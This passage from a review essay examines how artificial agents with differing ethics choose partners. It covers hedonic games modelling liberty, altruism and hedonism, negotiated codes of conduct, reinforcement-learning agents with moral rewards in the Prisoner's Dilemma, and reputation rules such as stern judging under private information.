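Deciding whether any division satisfies everyone is harder. Even without agents like Juniper, the problem is NP-complete, which means a proposed solution is easy to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. With agents like Juniper, it can require a search within a search, because checking each candidate division also means looking for another division that beats it. But if all the agents share Juniper's standard, an acceptable division always exists.

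These results describe the worst cases, and a computer can try all 877 ways to divide seven agents into groups. But 20 agents can be divided in about 52 trillion ways, and each agent would first have to rank the 524,288 groups it could belong to. A large market would need a shorter way to describe preferences, such as a score for each possible partner.

### Liberty, altruism and hedonism

Boissier and colleagues also use standards to represent values. They define each value by the moves it makes desirable, where a move means that one or more agents leave their groups to form a new group or join an existing one. A division is stable if no agent has a move that fits its value. They define three values:

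- **Liberty** favours any move that hurts neither the agents one joins nor the agents one leaves.
- **Altruism** favours a move that one makes by oneself, that benefits at least one other agent and that hurts no other agent.
- **Hedonism** favours a move that benefits oneself, everyone one joins and everyone one leaves.

The definition of liberty draws on Mill, Montesquieu, Durkheim and the 1789 French Declaration of the Rights of Man, which describes liberty as doing anything that does not harm others. The definition of hedonism follows Nicolas Chamfort, who advised people to enjoy themselves and give enjoyment without harming anyone. A weaker version of hedonism requires only that the move benefit the mover and hurt nobody. A more extreme form of altruism, named "altruistic suicide" after Durkheim, requires that the mover not gain.

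If all the agents are hedonists in this sense, a stable division always exists, but altruists may never find one. Suppose again that Little John wants to be with Tuck, and Tuck wants to be alone. When they are apart, an altruistic Tuck joins Little John to please it. When they are together, an altruistic Little John leaves to please Tuck, and the cycle repeats.

The same two agents have no stable division under liberty, for a less convincing reason. When they are apart, Tuck is free to join Little John, since this hurts nobody but Tuck. Being free to do something is not a reason to do it, but the model's definition treats this move as one that Tuck wants to make, although Tuck would rather be alone.

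It also gives Tuck too little freedom to leave. When the two are together, Tuck is not allowed to go, because Little John would lose a companion it likes. People who leave a club are not usually thought to harm the members who enjoyed their company, and most defenders of liberty would want to protect their right to leave. Requiring the mover to gain would turn liberty into the weaker form of hedonism. This would stop Tuck from joining against its own wishes, but would still keep it in a group it wants to leave.

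### Moral theories or attitudes to leaving

*Modélisation de valeurs humaines*, a journal article on the same three values, presents this approach as a model of virtue ethics, in which an agent's behaviour supports a cardinal moral value. The standards resemble a small theory of the right, because they determine when an agent may change groups given everyone's preferences, but they contain no theory of the good. An agent can therefore satisfy the definition of altruism by joining a gang that robs the poor, as long as the gang's members are pleased to have it and the agent's former companions don't mind.

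The standards also leave out much of what matters under the main families of moral theory when an agent leaves a group. A duty-based agent might stay because it promised to, but the conditions cover only who moves and what the agents prefer, not promises. A consequentialist would want to know whether one agent's large gain outweighs another's slight loss, but can't tell from rankings because they show only the order of an agent's preferences, not their strength. A virtue-based agent would expect its altruism to affect how it treats others within the group, not just how it moves between groups.

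In the model, people outside a group have no say over it. The Sheriff can rank only the groups it might belong to, so it cannot express its objection to the existence of the Merry Men. The victims of the robberies don't count either, unless they are in a group that someone joins or leaves. Boissier and colleagues mention other games in which a group's worth depends on which other groups exist, but they do not use them to model values.

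The three values are therefore better understood as attitudes to leaving and joining groups. These attitudes matter morally, because an agent that abandons its companions whenever it sees a better offer is a bad partner even if it shares all their rules. But an agent would need to express the rest of its ethics in the game through its ranking of groups. It could, for example, rank each group by the lowest conformity ratio among the other members. Tuck would then rank any group containing a habitual thief near the bottom.

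By 2018, nobody in the project had combined the hedonic games with the model of ethical trust between pairs of agents. Boissier and colleagues developed the two separately and named combining them as the main task for future work.

### Agreeing on a code of conduct

Agents who cannot find companions with the right ethics might instead negotiate a shared ethics. *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems* (Nallur and Collier, 2019) proposes a way for programs to do this. Nallur and Collier point out that programs from different makers increasingly have to work together, such as self-driving cars on the same road or robots with different roles in a care home. Even if each program behaves acceptably by itself, their combined effect may be bad, and one program's designer cannot foresee all its encounters with the others.

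In their proposal, agents play a series of different games. They might play 100 rounds of a game that rewards players for choosing the less popular option, then 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The agents need to simulate the consequences of their actions and recognise one another from one game to the next, which players in such simulations usually can't do. They also need a way to bargain, in which one agent proposes a rule for a certain context and the others accept or reject it.

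During a game, each agent adjusts its strategy to do better. Between games, it adopts the rules it has negotiated as its code of conduct. Agents that do well survive and reproduce, as in other evolutionary simulations, so codes that benefit their followers spread. Nallur and Collier count a code as the society's ethics if most agents still hold it at the end of the tournament. They expect different groups to develop different codes, as happened in human societies.

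Nallur and Collier report no results, because the system was still under construction. They draw their support from anthropology and game theory. Hunter-gatherers who shared food were better protected against starvation, and mutual cooperation can be stable among players who expect to meet again and can easily monitor each other. This makes it plausible that agents could sustain a code, but it doesn't show that the code would be good. Repeated games can sustain many arrangements, including unfair ones, and they acknowledge that each agent's negotiating strength will affect the outcome.

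Their design also assumes that agents never break a code they have agreed to, which removes the problem that makes partner selection necessary. A tournament with this assumption could show which codes help agents who keep them, but not which codes agents would keep if they could profit from cheating.

Selection for success might not favour Tuck's view of theft either. If Robin Hood and Tuck negotiated a code, Tuck could propose a ban on all stealing, and Robin Hood could propose a ban only on stealing from the poor. Robin Hood's code would bring in more money, and it would probably do better in the tournament unless the rich could retaliate or refuse to deal with thieves. But its success would not give Tuck any reason to think it right.

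Nallur and Collier recognise the risk that agents could settle on a code that people find unacceptable. They suggest preventing this with a grammar, a set of formal rules that would make certain codes impossible to construct. But whoever writes the grammar would be choosing part of the agents' ethics in advance, which the proposal was meant to avoid. For example, a grammar that could not express a permission to steal would settle the dispute between Robin Hood and Tuck before they began to bargain.

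## Learning agents with different moral rewards choosing partners

Unlike Nallur and Collier's agents, which always keep their agreements, the agents in other experiments have promised nothing. They learn from experience whether to cheat and which partners to avoid. Most of these experiments use the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The usual payoffs are:

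| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 for each | 0 for the agent, 4 for the partner |
| **Agent defects** | 4 for the agent, 0 for the partner | 1 for each |

An agent gains one point by defecting and its partner loses three, whatever the partner does. In the repeated version, a defection can provoke retaliation or put off future partners.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and updates its estimates of how much reward each action brings in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random to keep learning about the alternatives.

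### Selfish agents that choose their partners

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained agents whose only reward was their own payoff. In every episode, each agent saw every other agent's last move and picked one agent to play with, which could not refuse. The two then played one round, each knowing the other's last move.

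An agent that knows only its partner's last move has four possible strategies. It can always cooperate, always defect, copy that move (tit-for-tat) or do the opposite.

When Anastassacos and colleagues paired the agents at random, the agents learned to defect. With partner choice they also began by defecting, but after about 2,500 episodes they had become better at finding cooperators and exploited them. Cooperators now played more often than defectors, and some agents learned to retaliate, which made exploitation less rewarding. By 10,000 episodes mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and about 90% of the partners that agents picked had cooperated in their last game. After about 15,000 episodes the population was largely stable, with most agents playing tit-for-tat.

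These agents had no ethics and saw only one past move by each candidate, yet they learned to pick cooperative partners. This supports the sceptical view that agents can choose partners without assessing their morals, at least where doing wrong means harming the partner. The game has no third parties whom the partners could harm, such as villagers living next to a coal mine.

The short record also made partner selection unfair. A tit-for-tat agent that punished a defector had a defection on its own record in the next episode, so others were less likely to pick it. Midway through training, the agents that always cooperated earned the most, because they avoided this disadvantage while benefiting from others' punishment of defectors. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, note that an agent's public reputation in this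 experiment consists of its most recent action. An exploiter could therefore repair its reputation by cooperating once.

### Nine kinds of reward

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) uses the same game and a similar selection procedure, but gives the agents different moral rewards. A selfish agent still learns from its payoff. The other eight types learn from a reward that represents a moral outlook, and their own payoff affects their learning only if the reward formula includes it.

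The table gives each formula and a worked example for one round. In this round, the partner cooperated in its last game and cooperates again. If the agent defects, it gets a payoff of 4 and the partner gets 0. If the agent cooperates, both get 3. In the formulas, r is the agent's payoff, r′ is the partner's, and d is the absolute difference between them.

| Type of agent | Reward | If it defects | If it cooperates |
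|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | r | 4 | 3 |
| Utilitarian | r + r′ | 4 | 6 |
| Duty-based | −5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Equality | 1 − d / (r + r′) | 0 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Anti-utilitarian | −(r + r′) | −4 | −6 |
| Malicious | 5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | 5 | 0 |
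| Inequality | d / (r + r′) | 1 | 0 |
| Aggression | 5 for defecting, otherwise 0 | 5 | 0 |

The utilitarian agent is a consequentialist, and the duty-based agent follows a norm. Tennant and colleagues treat equality and kindness as virtues, although equality depends on the outcome and kindness depends only on the agent's own move. The last four types are antisocial opposites of the four before them. The number 5 is slightly above the highest payoff in the game, and using smaller numbers did not change the overall results.

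In this round the selfish agent and the four antisocial types do better by defecting, and the four prosocial types do better by cooperating. The types divide differently when the partner defected last time and defects again. The agent and its partner get 1 each if the agent defects, or 0 and 4 if it cooperates. The utilitarian agent still prefers to cooperate, because a total of 4 is better than 2, even though the partner gets all of it. The equality agent now prefers to defect. The inequality agent prefers to cooperate, since being cheated is as unequal as cheating. The duty-based agent gets a moral reward of 0 either way, so it has no moral reason to cooperate or retaliate.

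### The populations and what the agents see

There are nine types of agent and nine populations of 16 agents, each with eight agents of a different type and one of each of the other types. Tennant and colleagues trained each population for 30,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs.

Before picking a partner, an agent sees only the last move of each of the other 15 agents, not their types, rewards or earlier moves. After the game, it uses its reward to update two neural networks, one for playing and one for picking partners. So a kind agent learns to pick partners with whom it earns rewards for kindness, while a selfish agent learns to pick partners who let it earn high payoffs.

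### How much the populations cooperated

Cooperation was highest in the populations with a utilitarian or a kind majority, at around 70% by the end. The kind-majority population reached this level early, fell to about 60% around episode 9,000 and then recovered. The utilitarian-majority population stayed at about 60% for the first 10,000 episodes and rose later. Cooperation soon settled at 60% with a duty-based majority, and was lower with an equality majority. It was lowest with an anti-utilitarian majority, because mutual defection gives the smallest total payoff.

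Much of the 70% cooperation follows from the choice of agents. Utilitarian, duty-based and kind agents learned to cooperate nearly all the time in every population. When any one of these types was in the majority, the three together made up ten of the 16 agents, or 62.5%, so the other six needed to add only a little cooperation to reach 70%.

The duty-based population had just as many committed cooperators but ended up about ten percentage points lower. Tennant and colleagues attribute the difference to the partners its duty-based agents chose.

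### Why duty-based agents chose partners who exploited them

The duty-based agents' reward led them to pick mostly anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which repeatedly defected against them. A duty-based agent loses 5 points if it defects against a partner that cooperated last time, and it can never earn more than 0. Its safest choice is therefore a partner that has just defected, because it cannot break its norm with that partner.

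The agent avoids only a small loss by picking habitual defectors as partners. Agents move at random in 5% of games, and half of those moves are defections, so an agent that has learned to cooperate still defects about 2.5% of the time. If it always picks partners that cooperated last time, it loses an average of 0.125 points per game through these random defections. Picking a habitual defector instead means giving up a payoff of about 3, but that payoff doesn't count towards its reward.

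Duty-based agents earned the lowest payoffs, but they often did well in moral terms, especially when they were in the majority. Anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents earned especially high payoffs in the duty-based population, where the agents they exploited chose them as partners. Duty-based agents made up half of that population, but in the last 100 episodes other agents picked them less than half the time, and even other duty-based agents usually preferred a different type.

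A duty-based agent could have picked a defector and defected in return without breaking its norm. But it kept cooperating, probably because it had learned to cooperate with cooperators and had no incentive to treat defectors differently. A small interest in its own payoff might be enough to change this. If we add a tenth of the payoff to the moral reward, picking a cooperator and cooperating is worth about 0.3 − 0.125 = 0.175, while picking a defector and retaliating is worth 0.1. The agent would then prefer the cooperator, and the penalty of 5 would still keep it from cheating. Tennant and colleagues plan to study rewards that combine moral and selfish motives but did not test any here.

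Other prosocial agents also earned less than selfish and antisocial ones. Kind agents get a reward for cooperating with anyone, and utilitarian agents would rather be cheated than defect in return. In the population with a selfish majority, selfish agents often picked duty-based and kind partners, as one might expect, but utilitarian and inequality agents were also relatively popular. Tennant and colleagues suggest that these two types had learned to cooperate with defectors, which fits their reward formulas.

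Kind and utilitarian agents collected the most moral reward in populations with an antisocial majority. For kind agents, this may be partly because the totals sum rewards over all games. A kind agent earns 5 points each time it cooperates, so its total keeps growing if an exploiter keeps picking it.

### Which agents drew selfish ones towards cooperation

In most populations the selfish agents learned to defect nearly all the time. They cooperated most in the population with an equality majority, where the single selfish agent learned to cooperate in nearly 40% of games. In the utilitarian population the selfish agent also cooperated more than elsewhere at first, but its cooperation rate fell to about 10% in the second half of training.

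Tennant and colleagues point out that the equality agents in this population also cooperated about 40% of the time, and infer that this drove the selfish agent to do the same. This may be because an equality agent gets a reward of 1 when both players make the same move and 0 otherwise, so it should try to match the move it expects from its partner. A selfish agent gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting against a perfect matcher, but 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting against a kind agent. The kind agent is therefore the better partner for anyone who plays with it, but it gives a selfish agent no reason to cooperate.

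This would also explain why the selfish agents turned out worse here than in the earlier experiment, where they played only each other. Those agents learned to retaliate because retaliation increased their reward, and this made cheating unattractive. The mixed populations contain several agents whose rewards favour cooperating with cheats, or at least give them no reason to stop. A selfish agent can keep exploiting these agents, who can't escape because nobody can refuse to play. Confirming this would require an all-selfish population in the same set-up, but all nine populations contain every type. Tennant and colleagues also report no comparison with random pairing, so their results don't show how much partner choice contributed to cooperation.

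The abstract's claim that "certain types of moral agents" can steer selfish agents towards cooperation therefore rests mainly on one type. Even with that type, the selfish agent defected in most of its games, and the equality agents achieved equality as often by defecting together as by cooperating.

### Observed moves or moral judgement

The agents in this experiment estimate how much reward they will get from playing with a partner, based on everyone's last moves and their own past rewards. The moral content of these rewards concerns the agent's own conduct or the outcome for both players, but never the partner's conduct alone. Because the agents never evaluate whether a partner acted rightly, nothing in the experiment corresponds to an ethical image.

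With the same norm, the two methods can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a duty-based agent watches a kind agent cooperate in ten games and an aggressive agent defect in ten, all against opponents that had cooperated the time before. If the duty-based agent calculated conformity ratios using its own norm, the kind agent would score 1 and the aggressive agent 0, so the duty-based agent would choose the kind one. If it is instead rewarded only for its own obedience, it learns to choose the aggressive one.

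The agents also see too little to apply most of these moral standards to others. Under the duty-based norm, a defection is wrong only if the opponent's previous move was to cooperate, but the list of last moves doesn't show what each move was a response to. To judge by utilitarian or equality standards, an agent would need to know the payoffs, which depend on both players' moves. Only a standard like kindness, which treats every cooperation as right and every defection as wrong, could be applied to a single move. Research on assessment rules addresses this problem directly, since such rules can take into account whom an agent defected against.

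An observer can learn even less from a single move about why an agent made it. A utilitarian agent and an inequality agent can both cooperate with a habitual defector, one to raise the total payoff and the other to make the outcome unequal.

The agents may have had slightly more information than this. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) observes that the selection network in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment had implicit information about each candidate's identity. Tennant and colleagues' network also receives its list of moves with each candidate in a fixed position, so an agent could learn that the seventh candidate tends to bring good rewards, whatever its last move was. This would be a kind of performance-based reputation, with performance measured in moral reward.

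So the study is evidence about what happens when agents with different moral motives choose partners by their moves, but it is little evidence about whether they would do better by judging each other's ethics. The duty-based agents' failure may even support judging partners' ethics. They ended up with bad partners because their own ethics did not concern what their partners did, and a rule against dealing with agents that betray cooperators would have excluded the partners they favoured.

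### Less information, more information and larger groups

Most related work since then has returned to selfish agents and examined how much they need to know about each other. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) studied agents that can only leave a partner and take a random new one. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, a later paper by Leung, Turrini and colleagues, cites that study as a case in which cooperation emerges with minimal power to select partners.

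The later paper, presented at a 2026 conference, removes the assumption that everyone sees everyone's last move. When agents could remember only what others had done to them, fewer than 20% of interactions ended in mutual cooperation. This rose to over 40% when the agent that had been picked also used the game to learn whom to pick in future. Leung and colleagues then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game. In a population of 30, mutual cooperation rose above 90%. With 50 agents it was about 85%, and adding a second observer raised it above 90%.

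Observers made the agents less dependent on familiar partners. The agents picked an average of 4.26 different partners per episode, compared with 1.5 when they had only their own experience. This is encouraging for a judge in a large market, because it suggests that agents can find good partners after seeing only a small part of what goes on. But these agents only had to record whether a move was cooperative. Leung and colleagues contrast this with reputation, which typically requires a shared understanding of which actions are good. *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026) examines how agents with partial information should assess one another.

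Son and colleagues instead gave agents more information. Their 32 selfish agents saw each candidate's last one, five or ten moves, and in half of the settings they also saw each candidate's identity, both when picking partners and when playing. Without identities, the length of the record made no significant difference to the final level of cooperation, but agents with longer records took about twice as long to reach it. Son and colleagues explain that exploiters used the longer records to tell which agents always cooperate and which retaliate, and picked the unconditional cooperators as victims.

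Knowing partners' identities reduced cooperation more. With a record of one move, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. A defector that knows who its partner is only has to learn to exploit one victim, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each of its exploiters separately. With records of five or ten moves, cooperation recovered to over 50%, and the difference from the settings without identities was no longer significant.

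This points to a risk in having agents publish ethical images of each other. A list of agents that never defect helps honest agents find good partners, but it also helps exploiters find targets. The risk is greatest when the listed agents cannot refuse a partner.

### Moral diversity or just diversity

A proof in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) helps explain why partner choice can make cooperation worthwhile. It concerns selfish learners that follow a fixed rule called Out-for-Tat, staying with a partner if both cooperated and otherwise drawing a new one at random. In the paper's version of the game, two cooperators get b each, two defectors get c each, an exploiter gets b + c and its victim gets 0. An agent therefore earns c less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever its partner does.

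Suppose each partnership can last at most two rounds, and half of the population always cooperates while the other half always defects. An agent that defects in the first round gets a random new partner, which cooperates with a probability of 0.5. An agent that cooperates has an even chance of having met a cooperator, which it keeps, and otherwise draws again. Its partner in the second round therefore cooperates with a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The gain of 0.25 equals the variance of the cooperation rates in the population, and Russell and colleagues show that this holds in general. Over both rounds, cooperating is better than defecting by

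b × variance − 2c.

If every agent cooperates equally often, the variance is zero and cooperating never benefits an agent, because a new partner is no better than the old one. The variance can't exceed 0.25, so b has to be more than 8c. Russell and colleagues give a weaker condition, b > 4c. The payoffs that Tennant and colleagues used correspond to b = 3 and c = 1, so b is too low for cooperation to spread in two rounds. Longer partnerships relax the condition, since a good partner is then worth more.

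So some disagreement about how to behave can help cooperation, because it gives agents a reason to be choosy about partners. But the formula includes only how often agents cooperate, not why. Agents could cooperate at different rates because of their ethics, or because some have had more time to learn.

The agents in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) do not differ morally. They are all selfish and short-sighted but learn at different speeds, and this variation alone can keep a population from ending up in universal defection.

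Other researchers are still developing the moral rewards themselves. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines concern for others' payoffs with concern for fairness and applies both to sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperating takes a series of actions instead of one choice. Testing moral diversity in such games would require a comparison group of selfish agents whose cooperation rates vary as much as the moral agents' do. If both groups cooperated equally well, the benefit would come from the variety in the agents' conduct rather than from their ethics.

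## Reputation when judges disagree about who is good

The learning agents in Tennant and colleagues' populations could see that a candidate had defected last time, but not whether it had defected against a cooperator or against another defector. Researchers study this distinction in models of indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those they consider good. An agent may never again meet a stranger it helped, but third parties who know about the help may help the agent later.

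Most of these models use a donation game. A donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b, or refuse and pay nothing. Each observer then updates their image of the donor, which can only be good or bad, by applying an assessment rule to the observed act. In the examples below, helping costs 1 and gives the recipient 5.

Three types of agent usually compete. Unconditional cooperators help everyone, defectors help nobody, and discriminators help only the recipients they consider good.

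### Refusing to help a cheat

The simplest assessment rule is image scoring, which Nowak and Sigmund introduced in 1998. A donor gets a good reputation for helping and a bad one for refusing, whoever the recipient is.

Suppose Alder never helps anyone. Birch has always helped others but refuses to help Alder. Cedar sees this and now considers Birch as bad as Alder. If Cedar refuses to help Birch the next time they meet, anyone watching will consider Cedar bad as well. A single defector can start a chain of refusals among agents that would otherwise have helped each other.

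Birch can protect its reputation by giving up 1 to help Alder, which is worthwhile if a good reputation brings it 5 from the next donor. But if every agent does this, Alder gets help from everyone and has no reason to change.

Image scoring may be unstable because agents avoid punishing defectors in order to keep their own good score. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) traces this objection to Leimar and Hammerstein (2001). It cites the same paper, along with Panchanathan and Boyd's *A tale of two defectors* (2003), for rules that separate justified refusals from unjustified ones. Such rules would distinguish Birch, who had a good reason for refusing to help, from Alder, who did not.

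Birch would not have this problem if it could choose whom to help. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, let donors give to anyone in their group or to nobody. Image scoring led to cycles of cooperation and defection when he paired agents at random, but to almost maximal cooperation when donors chose. Given that choice, Birch could keep its good reputation by helping Cedar, without publicly refusing Alder. This supports using simple records in markets where agents pick their own partners, but not where they must answer every request.

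When donors cannot choose their recipients, observers need to take the recipient into account when judging the donor. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains that under the standing rule, everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone else in good standing. Under all four of the rules that researchers use most often, observers approve of helping a good recipient and disapprove of refusing one. The rules differ only when the observer considers the recipient bad.

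| Rule | A donor that helps a bad recipient becomes | A donor that refuses a bad recipient becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |

Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, named the last rule and found that it emerged from competition between groups. They attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity, since every situation has only one right act, and a bad agent can restore its reputation by acting rightly once. Under the more cautious "staying" rule of Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, an observer keeps its old opinion of any donor that meets a bad recipient.

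### Stern judging with private opinions

Stern judging works well if all agents share the same opinion of each agent. A discriminator then always does what the others think is right, so they consider it good unless they assign the wrong opinion by mistake. If this happens with probability e = 0.05, they consider a discriminator good 95% of the time.

Suppose that every agent is a discriminator and a stern judge, but forms its opinions privately. Let g be the probability that one agent considers another good. The donor and the observer each independently consider the recipient good with probability g. They agree if both consider it good or both consider it bad, which has probability g² + (1 − g)².

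If they agree, the donor does what the observer thinks right, and the observer considers it good with probability 1 − e. If they disagree, the donor either helps someone the observer considers bad or refuses someone the observer considers good. Both are wrong to a stern judge, so the donor comes out as good only by mistake, with probability e. Adding the two cases gives

g = (1 − e)[g² + (1 − g)²] + e(1 − [g² + (1 − g)²]) = e + (1 − 2e)[g² + (1 − g)²].

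The value g = 1/2 solves the equation at any error rate, because the square bracket is then also 1/2 and the right-hand side is e + 1/2 − e = 1/2. The only other solution, (1 − e)/(1 − 2e), is above 1 for any positive error rate below one half, so it can't be a probability.

If everyone starts good, e is 0.05, and agents renew all their opinions in each round, g falls quickly, to 0.95, 0.86, 0.74, 0.60 and 0.52 in the first five rounds and 0.50 in the sixth. Each mistaken opinion makes a donor do something that others consider wrong, and their new opinions of that donor lead to further disagreements. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) proves that reputations settle at a unique equilibrium under five common rules, including stern judging, whether opinions are public or private.

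A value of one half does more harm because it also stops agents from recognising defectors. A defector always refuses to help, so, barring errors, a stern judge considers it good whenever the judge thinks the recipient is bad. The probability that the judge considers a defector good is ge + (1 − g)(1 − e), which is also 1/2 when g is 1/2. Defectors therefore get as much help as discriminators but give none. With b = 5 and c = 1, a discriminator earns 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2 per round on average, and a defector earns 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Raising the benefit doesn't help discriminators catch up, because both types receive half of it.

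### Judging from the donor's point of view

Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019) propose a solution in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*. When Cedar sees Birch refuse Alder, Cedar can consider whether Birch thinks Alder is bad, even if Cedar doesn't. This resembles the partly informed judgment in which Robin Hood borrowed Little John's beliefs, except that Cedar borrows only Birch's opinion of Alder.

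Let observers adopt the donor's view of the recipient with probability E, which Radzvilavicius and colleagues call empathy. A discriminator always acts rightly by its own view, so the square bracket in the formula becomes

E + (1 − E)[g² + (1 − g)²].

With e = 0.05, the share of agents considered good is 0.50 for E = 0, 0.81 for E = 0.5, and 0.95 for E = 1. Radzvilavicius and colleagues' equations reduce to this formula if every agent is a discriminator and donors always make the donations they intend. If donors sometimes fail to do so, the share at E = 0 is still one half.

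The table compares the four rules using the same equations. It gives the share of discriminators and of defectors that an observer considers good, in a population of discriminators with e = 0.05.

| Rule | Discriminators, E = 0 | Defectors, E = 0 | Discriminators, E = 1 | Defectors, E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Shunning | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
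| Simple standing | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Stern judging | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Image scoring also gives discriminators a value of one half, but it identifies defectors, and disagreement cannot affect it because it ignores the recipient's reputation. This fits the 100-agent simulations by Radzvilavicius and colleagues, in which stern judging produced the most cooperation when empathy was high and image scoring produced the most when empathy was close to zero.

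Simple standing without empathy gives exactly the same share as stern judging with E = 0.5. In half of the cases where a donor and an observer disagree about a recipient, the donor has helped someone the observer considers bad. An observer using simple standing excuses this half, and a stern judge with E = 0.5 also excuses half of the disagreements.

All these figures assume that the population is very large, that everyone uses the same rule, and that opinions settle before any agent changes its strategy. They also assume that each observer watches a different interaction and that all observers make mistakes equally often. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) and *Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness* (2025) instead let some agents misjudge more often than others.

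A more doubtful assumption in the equations is that defectors consider as many recipients good as everyone else does, and refuse to help them anyway. An observer with E = 1 therefore considers nine defectors in ten bad. But a defector might sincerely consider everyone bad, or say that it does. Every refusal would then be justified by the defector's stated view, and the same observer would consider 95% of such defectors good. Empathy works only if the observer knows the donor's opinion and the opinion has some basis. A program could publish its list of good and bad agents in advance so that it couldn't invent an excuse afterwards, but the list might still be unreasonable.

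Radzvilavicius and colleagues also let agents copy the empathy of others that earn more, so agents keep their empathy only if it increases their payoff. For stern judges with e = 0.05 and b = 5c, their formula gives an empathy threshold of 0.27. A population that starts below this threshold loses its empathy and then its cooperation. One that starts above it moves to an empathy of 0.73, where observers consider 91% of agents good. If b is less than about 3.5c, there is no threshold, and empathy always disappears.

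### Simulations with private and noisy information

Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight combinations of an assessment rule and a rule for action, known as the leading eight, that maintain cooperation when everyone agrees on everyone's reputation. Simple standing and stern judging are the two simplest. The other six also depend on whether the donor was good before it acted.

Hilbe and colleagues tested all eight strategies with private opinions. In their main simulations, each of 50 agents saw 90% of the interactions between others and mistook help for refusal, or the reverse, 5% of the time. Each strategy was tested separately against both unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection, and agents tended to imitate those who earned more. The benefit of receiving help was again five times the cost of giving it.

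Four of the eight strategies, including stern judging and simple standing, were in use less than 1% of the time, and defection was in use for nearly all the rest. A fifth, judging, was in use half the time, but its followers came to consider everyone bad and helped nobody. Two others were in use 30.0% and 24.4% of the time. Only consistent standing did well, at 89.1%. It resembles stern judging, except that a bad donor who meets a bad recipient should help.

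Even when everyone used the consistent standing rule and saw every interaction, the cooperation rate fell below 70% once the error rate passed 5%. Under this rule, a population always recovers from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new mistakes accumulate in the meantime.

In a separate simulation with equal numbers of stern judges, unconditional cooperators and defectors, the stern judges considered 50% of the defectors good. Many agents in this population watched the same interaction, so the 50% result doesn't depend on each observer seeing a different interaction.

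The failure of simple standing is more surprising, since the calculation above gave it 0.81 for discriminators and 0.22 for defectors. Those figures apply when nearly everyone discriminates. Where defectors are common, they mostly meet each other, and under simple standing they become good by refusing to help bad recipients. A few discriminators in such a population would waste their help on defectors. Simple standing may therefore protect existing cooperation but be unable to start it.

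### The same rule or different rules

So far all the judges have used the same rule and disagreed only about particular agents. Suppose Cedar and Dogwood are both stern judges, and Birch helps Alder. Cedar knows that Alder is a defector, but Dogwood has never seen Alder refuse anyone, so Cedar considers Birch bad and Dogwood considers Birch good. They would agree if Dogwood had watched Alder for longer.

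If Dogwood follows simple standing instead, it can know everything Cedar knows about Alder and still approve of Birch, because it sees nothing wrong with helping a defector. If Elm then refuses Birch, Cedar thinks Elm did right and Dogwood thinks Elm did wrong. They might agree about the refusal if they both adopted Elm's opinion of Birch, but they would still judge Birch's original gift differently.

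Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin model both kinds of disagreement in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022), later published as *Evolution of norms for judging social behavior*. They divide a population into groups that judge independently and may use different rules. Members of each group share all their opinions, through gossip or a common institution. The table shows the results for two equal-sized groups made up entirely of discriminators. Judges make mistakes 2% of the time, and donors fail to carry out 2% of their intended donations.

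| Judging group | Other group | Share of own group considered good | Share of other group considered good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Stern judging | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Stern judging | Simple standing | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Simple standing | Stern judging | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Simple standing | Simple standing | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Two groups of stern judges each consider fewer than half of the other's members good, even though they follow the same moral rule. A stern group and a lenient group think much better of each other, although their rules differ. An agent that looks for partners with the same moral theory could therefore do worse than one that looks for lenient partners, unless it also has the same information as its partners.

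Kessinger and colleagues then let agents move to the group that earns more. Write g₁₂ for the share of group 1 that group 2 considers good, and the other shares in the same way. When the groups are equally large, group 1 grows if

(b − c)(g₁₁ − g₂₂) + (b + c)(g₁₂ − g₂₁) > 0.

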